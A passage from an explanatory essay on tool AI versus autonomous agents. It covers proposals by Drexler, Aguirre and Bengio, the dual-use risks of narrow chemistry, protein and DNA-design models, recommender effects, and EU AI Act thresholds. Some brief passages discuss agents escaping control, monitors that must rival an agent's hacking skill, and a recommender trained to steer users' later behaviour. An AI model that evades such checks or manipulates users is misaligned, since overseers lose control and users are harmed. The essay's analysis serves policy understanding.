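He also expects capable services to help people control dangerous agents. This is more promising, and it is the best reason to doubt that the most capable system alone determines the risk. An agent only slightly more capable than the systems guarding against it may not be able to do much damage. But those systems would have to be nearly as good as the agent at hacking and planning, and most narrow models in production are much worse at both. Some services could also make an agent more dangerous, since an assistant that can call payment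 software and a factory controller can do more harm than one that can only write.

The persistence of narrow machine learning in production does little to strengthen or weaken the case for worrying about AI agents. It is evidence against the prediction that a general system would quickly take over every task, but people can worry about agents without believing it.

### Tool AI as a policy

Narrow models are more useful as evidence of how much society would lose by not building autonomous general agents. Card networks, weather centres and biologists already get a great deal of value from systems that return only a score, a forecast or a structure.

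Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, makes this kind of argument in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that tool AI can provide most of what people want without that combination. He proposes capping computation at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it, and applying the strictest legal liability to systems that combine all three properties.

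Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another alternative in 2025, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. The system would have no goals in the world. It could help with research, or check an agent's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm.

| Proposal | Breadth of knowledge | Freedom to act |
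|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Any | Bounded tasks, with people choosing between plans |
| Aguirre's tool AI | Can be broad, if the system isn't also highly capable and autonomous | Allowed in narrow or weaker systems |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Broad | None: it answers questions |

Today's narrow models are weak evidence that Scientist AI would work, because Scientist AI would need very broad knowledge. Someone could also run it in a loop that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal, then carries out that action. A weather model can't be used this way because it predicts only the weather.

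The value of existing tools also doesn't show how much more value agents would add. If tools could deliver $9 trillion of a possible $10 trillion in benefits, society might be willing to give up the last trillion for safety. But each company would still want a share of that trillion, so the competitive pressure Gwern describes would remain. Companies therefore seem unlikely to stick to tool AI voluntarily, which may be why Aguirre asks for legal limits.

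### Risks from narrow systems

A narrow system can still be dangerous. Drexler devoted a chapter of his report to the risks of AI services, including help for bad actors, addictive applications and faster development of dangerous agents.

Chemistry and biology provide the clearest examples, because a harmful design can be dangerous even if the model that produced it can't act. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a test of their company's model for designing drug molecules, which normally penalised toxicity. When they rewarded toxicity instead, the model produced 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, and some of the new ones might be harmless or impossible to produce.

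Protein-design models make it harder for companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported using such models to rewrite 72 proteins of concern as more than 70,000 variants. Some screening programs missed many of these. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their function. The team worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would be harmful.

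In another experiment that year, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to design about 300 genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and making a virus still takes skill and equipment. But a general-purpose model might help a less skilled person use such tools, so the risks from narrow and general models can add to each other.

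The evidence on recommenders is more mixed. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days. Users who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

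These results are compatible, because showing posts in chronological order doesn't necessarily remove hostile ones. Neither experiment could measure how recommenders affect a whole society over many years, since everyone else kept using the normal feed. The harm could be larger than these tests suggest, or close to zero.

Recommenders can also be trained for long-term effects. Gwern quotes a 2019 talk about YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, which accounted for each recommendation's later effects. The speaker called it the largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The model only picked videos, but engineers had trained it to change what people would do later, though this isn't evidence of harm. Gwern suspects that Google Maps is a "secret agent" for a similar reason, because Google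 presumably keeps testing changes on users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. If so, a narrow model can be part of a system with broader aims than the model's output suggests.

### How the law defines generality

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, which can apply to narrow models as well as general ones. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems.

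In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. But the guidelines exclude large models with a narrow range of abilities. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if it writes text and its training took 10^24 operations. Meta's GEM would presumably fall outside the definition too, whatever its size, because it predicts responses to ads.

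The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then evaluate it for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Under the guidelines, a company that adapts a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most companies stay below that threshold, and a firm that fine-tunes a language model to read invoices would use far less.

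The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Bengio, makes a similar distinction. It focuses on general-purpose AI, especially the new risks that come with the most advanced abilities, so credit scoring and factory inspection are outside its main scope. It does consider specialised biological tools in its discussion of biological weapons.

Regulating models by their generality makes sense for the risk from agents, because an agent needs many abilities to escape control. It works less well for biological design. Training Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 operations, some 20 times the Commission's threshold, but the model generates DNA rather than text or images, so it probably doesn't count as general-purpose. To prevent the design of dangerous viruses, a regulator would need a rule based on what a model can produce, however narrow the model is.
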